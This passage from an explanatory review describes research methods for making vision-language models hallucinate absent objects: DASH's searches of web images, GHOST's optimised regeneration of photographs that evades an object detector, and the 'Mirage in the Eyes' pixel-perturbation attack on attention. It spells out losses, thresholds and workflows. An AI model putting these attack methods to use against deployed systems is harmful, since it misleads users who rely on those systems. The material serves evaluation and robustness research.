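DASH-OPT changes the diffusion model's three inputs rather than the image's pixels. These inputs are the random noise the model starts from and two encodings of the description, one from each of its text encoders. The model usually turns them into a plausible picture, so raising p("Yes") tends to require a visible change in what the picture shows. Augustin and colleagues describe this as optimising over the "natural image manifold", the set of images that look natural. Changing the pixels directly would probably have produced a faint adversarial pattern,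 which is useless in a query because no photograph on the web contains it.

DASH also uses a one-step generator because it reduces the computation needed. To work out how to change the inputs, the program has to trace the effect of each one through the generator, then through the tested model and the detector. If the generator used dozens of denoising steps, the program would have to trace the effect through every step. With a single step, 25 updates take 50 seconds to a minute per image on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

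The table below shows the probability of "Yes" at every fifth update in two of these runs with PaliGemma, a Google model with 3 billion parameters. The detector's confidence was 0.00 at each of these updates.

| Target object | Start | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Bathtub | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.47 |

The leopard run began with "A close-up of a rock's cracks and fissures", and beads appeared in the picture during the run. The bathtub run began with scented lotions on a shelf and ended with a person shopping for bath bombs. In both runs the probability barely moved for ten updates or more and then jumped. The probability can also fall again, as it did in the bathtub run, so DASH-OPT keeps the picture with the lowest loss instead of the last one.

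### From a query to a cluster

Both searches then follow the same steps. In the exploration phase, each of the 50 queries retrieves 20 images, for a total of 1,000 per object. The tested model answers whether the target object is visible in each image, and the open-vocabulary detector OWLv2 also checks for the object. DASH keeps an image as a hit if the model answers "Yes" and the detector's confidence is at most 0.1. Augustin and colleagues deliberately set this threshold low, but the object still appeared in 5.2% of a sample they checked by hand.

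In the exploitation phase, each hit becomes a new query, and its 50 nearest neighbours go through the same two tests. If 30 of the 1,000 images are hits, this brings in up to 1,500 more images to test. An accidental error will have few neighbours that also mislead the model, while a systematic one should have many.

DASH removes near-duplicates from the retrieved images, because fifty copies of one product photograph would look like a systematic error. By one estimate, duplicates make up as much as 30% of LAION, the family of web collections that includes ReLAION-5B. To find them, DASH compares the images with DreamSim, a network that measures how similar two pictures look to people, and it removes those with a similarity above 0.9.

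In the last step, clustering, DASH puts hits from the same exploration image into a small group, then merges groups that look alike. To compare two groups, it averages the DreamSim distances between every image in one and every image in the other. For example, if two groups of two images each have distances of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 between them, the average is 0.59. This is below the limit of 0.6, so the groups can merge even though one pair of images is further apart than the limit.

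A finished cluster contains only images that misled the model, so it doesn't show how many similar images the model answered correctly. A cluster of 100 bead photographs could come from 110 that DASH tried or from 2,000, which would mean an error rate of about 91% or 5%. "Systematic" here means that the error recurs on similar images, not that the model makes it on most of them.

### The clusters

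Augustin and colleagues ran DASH on PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, one built on the language model Vicuna and the other on Mistral. They took 380 object classes from four labelled collections, including COCO and ImageNet. They found more than 19,000 clusters with 950,000 images, or about 17 clusters and 830 images for each combination of object and model.

These totals show that there are many errors, but they aren't error rates, because they depend on how many queries DASH sends and how many similar pictures are on the web. A weakness involving mountain landscapes will produce a larger cluster than an equally serious one involving a rare instrument.

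Nobody had foreseen that beads would make PaliGemma report a leopard. DASH-OPT used its generated picture with beads as a query and retrieved real photographs of beads in which PaliGemma also reported a leopard. In hindsight, rows of beads may look a little like spotted fur, but Llama was instructed to suggest things that often appear alongside leopards, and beads don't.

Many of the text queries led to errors that are easier to understand than those from the optimised queries. PaliGemma wrongly detected hockey pucks in snowy landscapes (387 images), and the Mistral version of LLaVA-NeXT detected adhesive bandages in pictures of people holding an injured wrist (326 images). The optimised queries for the puck led to pictures of stacked oranges and other round things. These queries also led to blue furniture, where the Mistral version detected the fish called a bluehead, and to portraits of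 women, where the Vicuna version detected beehives, perhaps because a "beehive" is also a hairstyle.

Augustin and colleagues offer such explanations for several clusters, and at least one held up under a simple check. PaliGemma reported a ptarmigan, a bird, in pictures of mountains. Several peaks in the United States have "Ptarmigan" in their names, so some of the photographs might have shown those places. The researchers looked up several of the images and found that they showed other mountains with unrelated names. They conclude that the model connects the word with mountain scenery in general. The model may still have learned that connection from the place names, but the check can't show whether it did.

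They list every cluster for two objects, which allows a direct comparison of the two searches.

| Object and tested model | Search | Clusters | Images | Largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptarmigan, PaliGemma | DASH-LLM | 7 | 613 | 190 |
| | DASH-OPT | 21 | 5,079 | 1,556 |
| Baumkuchen, LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | DASH-LLM | 17 | 3,028 | 900 |
| | DASH-OPT | 40 | 3,428 | 844 |

For the ptarmigan, DASH-OPT's optimised queries found eight times as many images as Llama's descriptions. For Baumkuchen, a German layered cake, they found only 13% more images but more than twice as many clusters. Llama's descriptions had found images of German festivals, traditional buildings and crafts. DASH-OPT found many of these too, along with 111 images of fountain pens, 66 of wooden kitchen utensils and eight of cakes other than Baumkuchen.

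With all three models, the images from DASH-OPT were further from Llama's descriptions than those from DASH-LLM, which Augustin and colleagues take as a sign of greater diversity. Part of this difference follows from the design, because DASH-LLM retrieves the images closest to those descriptions. DASH-OPT's extra clusters are better evidence of diversity. But DASH-OPT both searches with an image instead of text and optimises that image, so the cluster counts can't show how much of the gain comes from the optimisation.

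### Rare objects, common objects and other wordings

Augustin and colleagues grouped OpenImages classes by number of training images and counted the misleading images that DASH found per object. DASH found the most for the rarest classes, which have 506 training images on average, and far fewer for classes with tens of thousands. DASH-OPT's advantage over DASH-LLM was largest for the common classes, where errors are harder to find and Llama's guesses are less likely to lead to one.

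PaliGemma's training could explain its trend. It included yes/no questions about objects in OpenImages, so the model had seen many examples of the common classes and few of the rare ones. The two LLaVA-NeXT models showed the same trend, though they were never trained on OpenImages. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the classes rare in OpenImages may also be rare in the much larger datasets used to train CLIP, which LLaVA-NeXT uses as its vision encoder. The detector could also contribute. If it recognises rare objects less reliably, it will miss them in more images, and those images will be wrongly counted as hallucinations.

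This trend helps explain why POPE has become easy. Its 80 kinds of object are common ones, such as chairs and dogs, for which models make the fewest false-positive errors. Models can still hallucinate common objects, though. PaliGemma hallucinated an apple in pictures of colourful wellington boots and a sausage in pictures of baobab trees.

For twelve common objects, Augustin and colleagues compared such images with their nearest neighbours in COCO's 80,000 training photographs and Objects365's 1.7 million. PaliGemma answered "No" for all of these neighbours. They conclude that the smaller collections don't contain images that cause the errors DASH found, and that the search needs billions of images. The examples support this, but each nearest neighbour is only one photograph, and another one in the same collection might still mislead the model.

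The errors also depend partly on how the question is worded. Augustin and colleagues tested each model on the DASH-OPT images made for it, using eleven wordings of the question. The Vicuna version of LLaVA-NeXT still answered "Yes" to 80% of the images on average, and the Mistral version to 79%. PaliGemma averaged 69%, but it answered "Yes" to 88% when asked "Can a … be seen in the image?" and to only 28% when asked "Is … in the image?", which resembles the questions in its training. That training seems to have taught PaliGemma to answer one form of the question more carefully, but not others.

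### DASH-B

Image collections made for one model are awkward for comparing several, so Augustin and colleagues also assembled a static benchmark, DASH-B. They criticized the existing benchmark POPE, on which PaliGemma answered "Yes" to only 137 of 4,500 questions about objects labeled absent. When they checked those 137 images, they found that 35 did contain the object and 31 were ambiguous, which leaves 71 clear errors, or 1.6% of the questions.

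To build DASH-B, they pooled the images from both searches and all three tested models. They kept only those that also misled two stronger models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-Vision-11B, to exclude errors peculiar to the original three. They then selected 70 objects, with 3 to 50 images each, and two people verified that the object was absent from every image. For each object, they added an equal number of Flickr photographs in which one person had confirmed that the object was clearly visible, bringing the total to 2,682 images.

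The table gives the scores of nine of the 18 models on the leaderboard, next to their accuracy on POPE. As before, recall is measured on objects that are present, and the true negative rate on objects that are absent.

| Model | POPE accuracy | DASH-B accuracy | DASH-B true negative rate | DASH-B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2% | 86.3% | 77.0% | 95.7% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.6% | 77.5% | 57.3% | 97.8% |
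| LLaVA-OneVision | 88.7% | 75.1% | 60.2% | 90.1% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 90.8% | 74.1% | 50.3% | 97.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 90.6% | 71.7% | 47.2% | 96.2% |
| Ovis2-8B | 94.9% | 71.4% | 44.8% | 98.0% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 87.2% | 62.0% | 26.4% | 97.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 88.0% | 61.7% | 30.1% | 93.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 87.6% | 53.7% | 10.4% | 96.9% |

The two benchmarks rank the models very differently. GPT-4o-mini has the lowest POPE accuracy on the leaderboard but the highest DASH-B accuracy, while Ovis2-8B is first on POPE and eighth on DASH-B. Some of the POPE figures, including those for GPT-4o-mini and InternVL2.5, come from an earlier publication, so small differences in POPE accuracy mean little. Larger models don't consistently do better. InternVL2.5's true negative rate rises between 8 billion and 26 billion parameters, then falls at 78 billion.

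Recall is at least 90% for every model on the leaderboard, so nearly all the differences in accuracy come from questions about absent objects. Accuracy makes the weak models look better than they are, because a model that always answers "Yes" would get 50%. Augustin and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the true negative rate and recall, which would be 0 for such a model. PaliGemma has an accuracy of 62.0% but a harmonic mean of 41.6%, and the Vicuna version of LLaVA-NeXT has an accuracy of 53.7% but a harmonic mean of 18.7%.

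The way the images were selected affects the ranking. The images without the object were drawn from errors made by PaliGemma and the two LLaVA-NeXT models, so these models' scores are too low for a fair comparison. Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-Vision-11B are missing from the leaderboard because those images were also chosen for having misled them. Close relatives of these five models may be at a disadvantage too. Since every one of these images had already misled at least three other models, GPT-4o-mini's score of 77% on absent objects doesn't mean that it invents an object in 23% of ordinary photographs.

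*FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of questions with one wrong detail hidden among several correct ones, reports newer scores on both benchmarks for five open models. The table shows each model's scores without the added training against hallucination that the study also evaluates.

| Model | POPE accuracy | DASH-B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OmniLMM-12B | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4% | 74.6% |
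| InternVL-3.5-8B | 88.6% | 68.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 88.2% | 58.0% |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 89.5% | 55.8% |

The POPE scores differ by at most about three points, while the DASH-B scores differ by as much as 23. InternVL-3.5-14B has the highest score on POPE and the lowest on DASH-B. If its recall is in the same range as that of the models on the leaderboard, it must have answered "Yes" for roughly 78% to 87% of the absent objects. OmniLMM-12B, a 2024 model, did better than three models from 2025, so this weakness doesn't simply disappear as models improve. Neither table includes a leading commercial model from 2026. The best score on the leaderboard belongs to a small commercial model from July 2024 and is weak evidence of how current systems would do.

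### What real photographs add, and what they cost

When a model makes an error on a generated picture, it could be reacting to traces that the generator left in textures and edges. DASH therefore discards the generated picture after the search and tests the model on the real photographs it retrieved. If the beads had misled PaliGemma only in the generated picture, the model would have answered "No" for ordinary bead photographs, and DASH would have dropped the trigger.

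ReLAION-5B contains many kinds of images from the web, so the "real" images DASH finds are not all photographs. Some of the clusters consist of harbours built in the video game Minecraft, surreal artwork or stylised objects. These images existed before the search, so they are still evidence that the model can fail on images it might be given. They are weaker evidence of how it handles photographs taken with a phone.

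Retrieval also misses some errors. An optimised picture may expose a genuine weakness, but DASH finds nothing if the collection has no close match or the index returns pictures that resemble it in some other respect. The results can also become harder to reproduce over time, because Augustin and colleagues released the retrieved images as web addresses, which can stop working.

DASH-OPT needs considerable computing time, but a university group could manage it. At 50 seconds per image, generating 50 images for each of 380 objects takes about 264 hours on one A100 for PaliGemma. Each of the two LLaVA-NeXT models takes another 317 hours, at a minute per image. The total is about 900 hours before any retrieved images are run through the tested models and the detector. DASH-OPT also needs white-box access to the tested model. DASH-LLM needs only the model's answers, so it would work with a commercial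 model, but it misses triggers that Llama doesn't suggest.

Finding objects that the model misses is harder with this method. Augustin and colleagues had a language model describe crowded scenes with the object at the side, then kept the images in which the detector found the object but the model being tested answered "No". They found clusters for several objects, including lamps and cellos. But the detector was less reliable for this search, and they recommend replacing it for any larger experiment. There are also fewer images to search, because far fewer images contain a given object than lack it.

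The main drawback of searching real photographs is the loss of control over the image. In the banana and knife example, the two pictures differed in little besides the stem, so the stem was the most likely cause. The photographs in a DASH cluster have beads in common, but they may also share a colour, a close-up view or a plain background, and any of these shared features could make PaliGemma report a leopard. The cluster narrows down the possible causes, but a person still has to guess which one is right.

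## Regenerating a photograph so that a model reports an absent object: GHOST

GHOST (Generating Hallucinations via Optimizing Stealth Tokens), which Yazdan Parast and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, restores the control over the image that researchers lose with DASH. It starts from a photograph without the target object and generates a new version that should look much the same to a person but make the tested model answer "Yes". The banana with the blade-like stem is one of its images.

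GHOST also uses less computation than DASH-OPT because it generates no images during optimisation. It changes only a CLIP embedding, then generates an image from the optimised embedding.

### Translating between two encoders

The generator is Stable Diffusion unCLIP, a diffusion model that takes a CLIP image embedding as its guide. The tested model can't use this embedding directly, because its language model expects a sequence of visual tokens from its own vision encoder. GHOST therefore needs a translator, called the mapper, and each tested model needs a separate one. For every training photograph, a program computes both the CLIP embedding and the real visual tokens, then adjusts the mapper to reduce the squared difference

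‖mapper(CLIP(image)) − encoder(image)‖²

The mapper is a small neural network. It makes one copy of the CLIP embedding for each visual token and attaches a learned vector to each copy. The same layers then turn each copy and its vector into one visual token. Without the learned vectors, all the tokens would be identical.

The mapper loses some of the picture's content. To measure how much, Yazdan Parast and colleagues had each tested model respond to 100 COCO photographs, once with the real visual tokens and once with the mapper's. GPT-4 rated how well each response agreed with COCO's object labels. The relative score is the rating with the mapper's tokens as a percentage of the rating with the real ones.

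| Tested model | Rating with real tokens | Rating with mapper's tokens | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 89.6 | 68.1 | 76.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 84.9 | 46.3 | 54.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 94.0 | 71.1 | 75.6 |

Qwen2.5-VL is an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. LLaVA-v1.6 is another name for LLaVA-NeXT, here in the Mistral version that DASH also tested. GLM-4.1V-Thinking is an open 9-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

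The paper concludes that the mapper preserves most of the content, but this is too favourable for LLaVA-v1.6, whose rating fell by almost half. The loss matters because GHOST optimises the model's answer to the mapper's tokens. A model that answers "Yes" at that stage may answer differently when it receives the finished image through its own encoder.

### The loss

Let c be the embedding that GHOST changes and c₀ the embedding of the original photograph. The program starts with c = c₀ and then lowers

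loss = −log p("Yes" | question, mapper(c)) + λ_clip · cos(c, text) + λ_reg · ‖c − c₀‖²

The first term rewards a "Yes", much as in DASH-OPT. At each update the program randomly picks one of six wordings of the question, such as "Do you see a knife in the image?" or "Can you find a knife in this picture?". This should prevent the search from finding an embedding that works with only one wording.

The second term discourages the search from adding a knife. Here "text" is a CLIP text embedding of the target object, averaged with 30% of the weight on "A photo of a knife", 40% on four general templates such as "A picture containing a knife", and 30% on up to five real COCO captions that mention a knife. The term replaces the detector in DASH-OPT's loss and is much quicker to compute, but it gives less assurance that the object is absent.

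The third term keeps the embedding close to that of the original photograph, so that the new image shows the same scene.

For Qwen2.5-VL, λ_clip is 15 and λ_reg is 10. Lowering the cosine similarity by 0.1 therefore reduces the loss by 1.5, as much as raising p("Yes") from 0.18 to 0.8. Moving the embedding towards the description of a knife increases the loss substantially, so the search has to use other cues to produce a "Yes".

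### One photograph from start to finish

In one example, the target object is a knife, and the photograph shows an object that Qwen2.5-VL described as a toothbrush with a piece of paper stuck to it. COCO's labels list no knife in the photograph, and among such photographs it is one of the 1,000 whose CLIP embeddings are closest to the word "knife". Choosing photographs by this similarity favours scenes that have something in common with the target. Qwen2.5-VL answers "No" when asked whether the photograph shows a knife, so the photograph stays in the experiment.

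The program now updates the embedding repeatedly, checking p("Yes") after each update, and stops when the probability reaches the threshold of 0.8. If p("Yes") is still below 0.8 after 100 updates, the program stops without generating an image for that photograph.

Once the embedding has passed the threshold, unCLIP turns it into a picture. The program compresses the original photograph and adds noise to it, then unCLIP removes the noise, guided by the new embedding. This keeps the layout but brings in the misleading cues. The setting t, which is 30 here, controls the amount of noise. The paper describes t as the number of noising steps, but in its experiments a lower t adds more noise. Because the noise is random, the program can make up to four images from one embedding.

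The open-vocabulary detector OWLv2 then checks each image for a knife, and GHOST rejects the image if the detector's confidence is 0.5 or more. DASH uses the same detector with a threshold of 0.1, so GHOST accepts some images that DASH would reject. The attempt succeeds if Qwen2.5-VL answers "Yes" for an accepted image.

In the toothbrush example, Qwen2.5-VL explained that the object had a handle and a blade that seemed to be decorated with an eye-like design. This is consistent with the model misreading an altered toothbrush, but not every example is so clear. Another photograph shows a kitchen with a stove and a sink, and the target object is a boat. Qwen2.5-VL answered that the regenerated version showed the interior of a boat, and mentioned a steering wheel, a sink and cabinetry. A detector that looks for boats is poorly suited to images of a boat's interior. If the new image does look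 like a boat's cabin, "Yes" is a reasonable answer and the image is poor evidence of a hallucination.

### How often GHOST succeeds

The main experiment covers ten COCO objects, including boats, buses, knives and vases, with 1,000 photographs for each. Yazdan Parast and colleagues first removed every photograph for which the tested model already answered "Yes". For Qwen2.5-VL, this removed 577 of the 10,000 photographs, probably including many in which the object was present but COCO's labels had missed it.

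| Tested model | Photographs tried | Successes | Success rate | Images generated | Images the detector rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 9,423 | 2,816 | 29.9% | 31,081 | 2,737 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 8,786 | 2,468 | 28.1% | 22,036 | 1,399 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 8,889 | 2,880 | 32.4% | 23,085 | 2,176 |

The last two columns are sums of the paper's counts for each object. The paper reports slightly higher success totals for LLaVA-v1.6 (2,462) and GLM-4.1V-Thinking (2,814), which would make their rates 28.0% and 31.7%.

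These rates count photographs, and most photographs got several tries. For Qwen2.5-VL, GHOST generated 11 images for every success, so about 9% of the images misled the model. Four independent tries at 9% each would succeed at least once 32% of the time, close to the reported rate. The rest of the images failed, even though all of them came from embeddings that had pushed p("Yes") to 0.8 or higher. The cue may have existed only in the mapper's tokens, or unCLIP may not have drawn it. The counts can't distinguish between these causes.

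A better mapper doesn't seem to guarantee more successes. LLaVA-v1.6 had by far the worst relative score, yet its success rate is less than two points below Qwen2.5-VL's. But GHOST failed at different stages for the two models. It generated an average of 3.3 images per photograph for Qwen2.5-VL, so most of the photographs must have passed the threshold. For LLaVA-v1.6 and knives, it generated only 1,092 images from 843 photographs, so the search must have failed for about half of the photographs before any images were generated from them.

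The success rate also depends on the target object. With Qwen2.5-VL, it ranges from 18% for clocks to 43% for bottles. The detector rejected 24% of the images for toilets but less than 1% of those for bottles. Perhaps GHOST rarely draws a bottle by accident, or perhaps the detector often overlooks one. If the detector does overlook bottles, some of the successes with bottles would be correct answers. People reviewed a sample of the successful images for all ten objects, and 86% of their votes on the Qwen2.5-VL images were that the object was absent.

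GHOST regenerates the whole picture from a partly noised version, so small details would change even if the embedding stayed the same. Some of these accidental changes might mislead a model, especially with four tries. Yazdan Parast and colleagues don't report how often the tested model answers "Yes" to photographs regenerated in the same way with the original embedding. That control would show how much of the 30% comes from the optimisation.

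### Other photographs and a higher resolution

To check whether GHOST depends on photographs that already resemble the target, Yazdan Parast and colleagues picked 200 photographs at random for each of four objects. GHOST succeeded with 309 of the 784 that remained after the usual filter, or 39%, compared with 32% for the same four objects in the main experiment. Random photographs need larger changes, so the researchers lowered the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 and added more noise. The higher rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that random photographs are easier. GHOST can work with unrelated scenes, but the resulting images differ more from the originals.

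GHOST also works outside COCO. With Qwen2.5-VL as the tested model, it succeeded with 918 of 3,332 photographs (28%) from ObjectNet, a collection designed to control for biases in object recognition. Success rates ranged from 12% for microwaves to 48% for wallets. The pillow category started with 400 photographs, but only 216 remained after the researchers removed those for which the model already answered "Yes". Either Qwen2.5-VL often reports absent pillows in ObjectNet's photographs, or many of them do contain a pillow.

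Most of the experiments used images of 336 × 336 pixels. With a new mapper for 756 × 756 pixels, GHOST succeeded against Qwen2.5-VL with 33% of the photographs for traffic lights and 32% for boats, compared with 31% and 28% in the main experiment. The higher resolution didn't make the model less vulnerable, at least for these two objects.

### How close the images stay to the originals

Yazdan Parast and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of images by the statistics of features that a neural network extracts from them. A lower FID means the collections are more alike. They compared GHOST with two ordinary ways of generating an image: Stable Diffusion 2.1 prompted with the photograph's caption, and unCLIP given the photograph's unchanged embedding. The columns show the model for which GHOST made the images.

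| Compared with | Generator | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-v1.6 | GLM-4.1V-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other COCO photographs | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 46.2 | 48.4 | 44.8 |
| | unCLIP | 46.5 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| | GHOST | 47.0 | 50.8 | 51.7 |
| The starting photographs | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 41.7 | 42.6 | 39.9 |
| | unCLIP | 31.7 | 35.5 | 32.1 |
| | GHOST | 25.0 | 26.4 | 34.9 |

For Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-v1.6, GHOST's images are about as realistic as ordinary generated pictures and closer to the starting photographs. The closeness is expected, since GHOST builds on a partly noised copy of the photograph, while a caption gives almost no information about its layout. For GLM-4.1V-Thinking, GHOST's images are less realistic than unCLIP's and further from the starting photographs.

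The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images region by region for brightness, contrast and structure, and is 1 for identical images. GHOST's images are closer to their originals, with an average SSIM of 0.61, than those from unCLIP (0.23) or Stable Diffusion (0.18). But a score of 0.61 also shows that GHOST changes more than one small detail of the photograph. Even in the banana picture, changes other than the stem may have contributed to the error.

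In a small study, volunteers rated how natural 30 GHOST images and 30 unCLIP images looked on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were almost identical, at 3.55 for GHOST and 3.56 for unCLIP, so GHOST doesn't make pictures look noticeably less natural than its generator already does. But only 58% of the ratings for GHOST's images were 4 or 5, and the volunteers rated no real photographs. The models may therefore be reacting partly to the artificial look.

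### What the threshold and the penalties change

Yazdan Parast and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 on LLaVA-v1.6, with 200 photographs for each of two objects. A higher threshold makes the search harder, so fewer photographs reach the generator, but the resulting images are more likely to mislead the model. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the number of successes hardly changed. The higher success rate is the best evidence that the optimisation affects the finished images, because a higher threshold wouldn't make errors more likely if they came only from regenerating the photograph.

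The weight λ_clip controls how strongly the search avoids the description of the target object. When it was raised from 5 to 15 with Qwen2.5-VL, the detector rejected fewer images, but a larger share of the images failed to get a "Yes". At 20, more searches used all 100 updates without reaching the threshold. A stronger penalty therefore makes the successful images more trustworthy but lowers the success rate. A GHOST success rate means little without this weight, because a researcher could raise the rate by lowering the weight and accepting images that come closer to showing the object.

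The researchers compared λ_reg values of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 on GLM-4.1V-Thinking. A higher value more strongly penalizes moving the embedding away from the original. Each comparison between two values used only the photographs for which the attack succeeded at both. Raising λ_reg from 1.0 to 2.0 lowered the FID between the generated images and the starting photographs from 148.9 to 138.7, while raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 lowered the FID only from 127.5 to 125.1. (FID rises when the sets of images are small, so these values aren't comparable with those in the table.) The researchers don't report whether the stronger penalty also lowered the success rate.

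GHOST chose its final settings based on image quality, success rate and human votes. This is sensible for a tool, but the reported results may be slightly better than a new user would get with an untried model.

### A model that reasons before it answers

GLM-4.1V-Thinking doesn't begin its output with "Yes" or "No", so GHOST can't raise the probability of the answer directly. Yazdan Parast and colleagues optimised a token in the reasoning instead. They also made the task easier by setting the threshold to 0.5 and allowing up to 125 updates per search and five images per embedding. Most importantly, they set λ_clip to 0.5, a thirtieth of its value for the other two models, and λ_reg to 1.5 instead of 10.

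The researchers attribute the lower quality of these images to the indirect target of the optimisation. The weak penalties are at least as plausible a cause, since the researchers' own experiment with λ_reg showed that a stronger penalty keeps the images closer to the originals. The detector rejected 9.4% of the images, only slightly more than the 8.8% for Qwen2.5-VL, so the weak penalty on the object's description didn't produce many obvious target objects. But nobody voted on whether these images contained less obvious ones.

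GLM-4.1V-Thinking's written reasoning gives some idea of how the errors happen. For one original photograph, it reasoned that the object was an elephant-shaped figurine, while a vase is a container for flowers, and answered "No". For GHOST's version, it wrote that the sculpture might have the shape of a vase, then that it might just be decorative, repeatedly wrote "Wait", and finally answered "Yes". In another original photograph, it found a sink, a mirror and toilet paper but no toilet. For GHOST's version, it wrote without hesitation that a white toilet was visible near the sink.

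The first example resembles a borderline judgement, and a yes/no score doesn't record the model's hesitation. In the second, the model either invented the toilet or correctly described one that GHOST had drawn and the detector had missed. Reasoning before the answer didn't prevent the errors, as the success rate of 32.4% was the highest of the three models. This doesn't show that reasoning makes a model more vulnerable, because weaker penalties gave GHOST more freedom with this model than with the others.

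### The comparison with DASH

Yazdan Parast and colleagues also ran DASH on COCO for the same ten objects. With Qwen2.5-VL, it found 57 misleading photographs using text queries (DASH-LLM) and 42 using optimised images (DASH-OPT). With LLaVA-v1.6, DASH-LLM found 153. They divide these counts by the 118,000 images in COCO, report 0.1% in all three cases, and compare this with GHOST's rates of 28% to 32%. In the abstract, they put the rate for earlier methods at around 1%.

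The percentages aren't comparable because GHOST's denominator is the number of photographs it tried to alter, but DASH never tries all 118,000. For ten objects, DASH's first stage would cover at most 10,000 photographs. The 153 finds would be 1.5% of that number, though this is a rough figure because some of them may come from the second stage.

The numerators differ even more, because GHOST creates new errors, whereas DASH can only find errors that a model already makes on existing photographs. As a rough indication of how many such errors exist, Qwen2.5-VL answered "Yes" to 577 of the 10,000 starting photographs before GHOST had changed anything. Not all of these answers are hallucinations, since COCO's labels are incomplete. GHOST's filter removes such photographs from its count, although they are the kind DASH searches for.

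COCO is also poorly suited to DASH because it is so small. In the original experiments, DASH-LLM found 78,500 images in ReLAION-5B for the same LLaVA model, or about 207 for each of 380 objects. On COCO it found about 15 per object, and more than half of those images were for bottles. The two experiments used different objects, and the original list includes many rare ones, but a collection of billions of images offers far more chances to find such images.

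Yazdan Parast and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that DASH was built to uncover natural failures in ReLAION-5B rather than to maximise the number of hallucinations, and offer the comparison only as a point of reference. They couldn't use ReLAION-5B because the search service was private. They also left out DASH-OPT for LLaVA-v1.6 because it needed more than the 80 GB of memory on their GPUs. The original DASH experiments ran it for that model with 40 GB, so the two implementations must differ.

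On an A100, GHOST takes 7 to 10 seconds per photograph, compared with 50 to 60 seconds for one optimised image in DASH-OPT. But only about three in ten photographs succeed, so each success takes roughly 30 seconds. In DASH-OPT, each optimised query led to an average of 12 misleading images from the web for PaliGemma and 7 for the Mistral version of LLaVA-NeXT. Testing the retrieved images takes additional time, and GHOST's figure excludes the time spent training the mapper, so neither method is clearly faster per misleading image.

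### Attributes, relations and practical limits

GHOST can also target statements other than "There is a knife". In a small experiment, Yazdan Parast and colleagues chose photographs for which the tested model answered "No" to a question about an attribute or a relation, then optimised for "Yes".

| Question | Photographs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Is someone holding a knife? | 100 | 16% |
| Is the clock hanging on the wall? | 74 | 36% |
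| Is the vase transparent? | 93 | 39% |
| Is the bottle made of glass? | 67 | 15% |
| Is the boat near the shore? | 53 | 55% |

The average is 32.2%, close to the rate for objects, but it measures only how often GHOST changed the model's answer to "Yes", not how many of those answers were hallucinations. An object detector can't check whether a vase is transparent, so the experiment used none, and the researchers report no human check in its place. If GHOST made the vase transparent or moved the boat closer to the shore, the model's "Yes" would be correct but still count as a success.

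GHOST needs white-box access to the tested model, because it trains the mapper on that model's visual tokens and computes gradients through its language model. It therefore can't optimise images for a commercial model such as GPT-4o, which can only be shown images optimised for another model. All three tested models are fairly small open models from 2024 and 2025.

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of GHOST or a method that builds on it. In early February 2026, the code page of Yazdan Parast and colleagues still had only a note that the code and instructions would follow soon. The most useful first step for an outside group would be to run the missing control, which is to regenerate the same photographs without changing their embeddings.

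The main practical limitation the researchers name is that GHOST works only with diffusion models that accept an image embedding as a guide, and many popular ones don't. A group that wanted more natural pictures couldn't simply replace unCLIP with a newer generator that takes only text.

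## Small pixel changes that disturb attention: the "Mirage in the Eyes" attack

GHOST, the method of Yazdan Parast and colleagues, visibly changes a picture, so someone has to check afterwards whether the target object now appears in it. An adversarial perturbation, a pattern of pixel changes too small for a person to notice, makes this check unnecessary because any accurate description of the original picture still applies. But we may learn little from the resulting errors about how models handle ordinary photographs.

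*Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) uses such perturbations to make models hallucinate more. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who built HaloQuest.) The attack is meant to make a model's whole description less accurate, not to target a particular object. It works on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one.

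### Attention and attention sinks

When a language model processes a token, it gives every earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights:

weight of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

It then adds up the tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its token's weight. If three image tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. If a comma with a score of 5 joins them, it gets 93.0% and the image tokens drop to 4.6%, 1.7% and 0.6%.

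A token that draws this much attention while carrying little content is an attention sink. One explanation is that the attention weights must add up to 1, so attention that isn't useful elsewhere still has to go to some token. A sink does no direct harm if its value vector is close to zero, because it then adds almost nothing to the output even when its weight is large.

Language models usually have a sink near the start of the prompt, and some image tokens, mostly from the background, also become sinks. Wang and colleagues study sinks in the answer as the model writes it. In LLaVA-1.5's answers, up to 73.5% of the sinks are tokens such as punctuation marks and articles.

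### The suspected link to hallucination

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to training data. Many models learn to describe images from examples written by GPT-4. These examples begin with what the picture shows, then gradually move on to summaries and associations. They measured how well each sentence fits its image by the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the sentence and the image. The fit declined after the first few sentences in both the training examples and the models' descriptions, and attention sinks tended to appear where it declined.

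The internal vectors of these sinks were also more similar to the average of the whole input than those of other tokens. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that a sink acts as a summary of the picture and the question. When generating later words, the model relies on this summary instead of the image and fills in details that the summary omits or distorts.

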